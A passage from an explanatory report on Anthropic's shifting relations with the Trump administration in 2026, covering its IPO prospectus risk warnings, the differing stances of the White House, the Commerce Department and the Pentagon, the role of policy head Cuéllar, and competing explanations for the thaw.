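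Anthropic also made its own gesture by pledging $150 million to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. That is six times what Brockman gave the pro-Trump group, although Anthropic's money supports public research rather than a politician's campaigns. Amodei had blamed the February break partly on the lack of donations, so the pledge could be a more respectable way of using money to improve relations. Anthropic could easily have had a commercial motive too, since the national laboratories already used its models and it expects science to become a large market for AI.

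### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October, a month after the dinner. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to Nolan, and the political risks listed show that the company did not consider its troubles over. The filing says that statements by the company and its executives "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", but it does not name Trump.

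The prospectus says the effects of such criticism could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for staff. Stanciuc reported that it also lists current problems, including the Pentagon case, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possibility that the Commerce Department will bring back export controls. The company also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. According to Nolan, it warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

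The warnings were more than routine, because the FTC inquiry and the court case were already under way. Lutnick had called Anthropic trustworthy eight weeks earlier, but the company still warned investors that his department might restrict its products again.

The filing also states that Anthropic has backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expects to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quoted Axios' conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Even if Anthropic hired Cuéllar to improve relations with the administration, it did not intend to stop speaking out.

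A day after the filing, Bonifacic (2026) predicted more trouble in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Over the next five weeks, the administration took no known step against the company comparable to those of February or June. Investors were not put off. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

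Trump's remarks in November were mixed. Early in the month he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He was more open to safety measures than in September, but still far from Anthropic's view that the law should require them.

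### The White House, Commerce and the Pentagon

"The administration" is too broad a term for these events, because its main parts did not move together:

| Part of government | Before 4 August 2026 | After 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Trump orders agencies to drop Claude in February; Wiles meets Amodei in April; Trump says in June that Anthropic is no threat | Trump mocks Amodei in September, dines with him and signs the Accord; deadlines follow in December |
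| Commerce Department | Lutnick restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifts the order on 30 June | Lutnick says he trusts Anthropic |
| Pentagon | Hegseth issues both designations in March and refuses in June to reconsider | The Section 4713 designation survives in court and stays in force |

Commerce changed its position the most because its dispute was about a technical problem that Anthropic could fix, and Lutnick could present the fix as his own success. The Pentagon's dispute was about who decides how the military uses Claude, which a new classifier could not settle. To settle it, Hegseth would also have had to abandon a position he had defended in two courts and called final.

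The White House's attitude toward Anthropic shifted back and forth with Trump's mood. It was clearly more open in December than in February, but the largest change came between April and June.

### Where Cuéllar appears in these contacts

No published account mentions Cuéllar taking part in the main autumn contacts. Curi named Brown as the person repairing relations with Commerce, and the dinner was between Trump and Amodei. Cuéllar was in India on 3 December, when the White House announced the Accord's deadlines.

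Cuéllar's absence from these stories proves little. Reporters write about presidents and founders, while a head of government relations does much of the job by arranging meetings and reading drafts. He could have prepared Amodei for the dinner or worked on the text of the Accord without anyone outside knowing. But reporters do sometimes name policy staff. Pearl (2026) noted in *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* that Wired had identified Sarah Heck, the head of policy, as Brown's partner in the June talks. If Cuéllar had taken over the relationship with Washington by September, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

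### Other explanations for the thaw

Anthropic's technological lead best explains why officials engaged with the company in the spring. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross all wanted to discuss Mythos, and officials could not prepare for its hacking abilities without talking to Anthropic. But the same abilities led Lutnick to restrict Anthropic's products in June.

Anthropic's size probably helped too, though it is harder to link to particular decisions. The company had grown large enough that another sudden order could hurt investors, customers and the data-centre construction that Trump was promoting, so the administration had less to gain from a fight. Anthropic also had a reason to seek better relations, as Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Reuters in June that stronger ties to the White House could raise investors' confidence. Yet the company's size did not stop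 the Commerce Department from issuing its directive eleven days after Anthropic announced its draft share registration.

Amodei's diplomacy had mixed results. His April visit and his meeting with Trump at the G7 each came just before a friendlier period, and Trump invited him in September. With other officials he seems to have been a liability. Wired's sources said he was difficult to deal with and did not listen, and that the June talks improved once Brown replaced him. One person on the calls said Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario". Anthropic disputed earlier claims that Amodei had refused to make himself available. The officials were anonymous and in the middle of a negotiation, so they had a reason to blame him. But Lutnick's answer in September, in which he praised the company instead of Amodei, fits their account.

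The prospect of losing in court may have given the administration a reason to settle, but this explanation fits only some of the dates. Wiles met Amodei three weeks after Lin's injunction, and Lutnick gave his interview five days after Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. But the Pentagon, which had the most at stake in court, made no concessions, and Lutnick's department was not defending the blacklist. Trump also invited Amodei to dinner in the same week that the government won in the D.C. Circuit, when it had less need to compromise. The rulings' more direct effect was to let civilian agencies use Claude again, whatever Trump thought of the company.

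The midterm elections are the most plausible explanation for the timing of the Accord. Voters were worried about AI, and Trump signed it five weeks before the elections. Appearing with the heads of the leading companies let him seem attentive to the danger without accepting regulation. The elections explain the April meeting much less well, and Trump is unlikely to have called fears of AI a hoax in mid-September if he was courting worried voters.

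Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Anthropic will soon have more allies in Congress on regulation, and it may depend less on the president's goodwill. Cuéllar worked under three Democratic presidents and had a part in California's AI law, so he may be more useful in Congress than he has visibly been at the White House.
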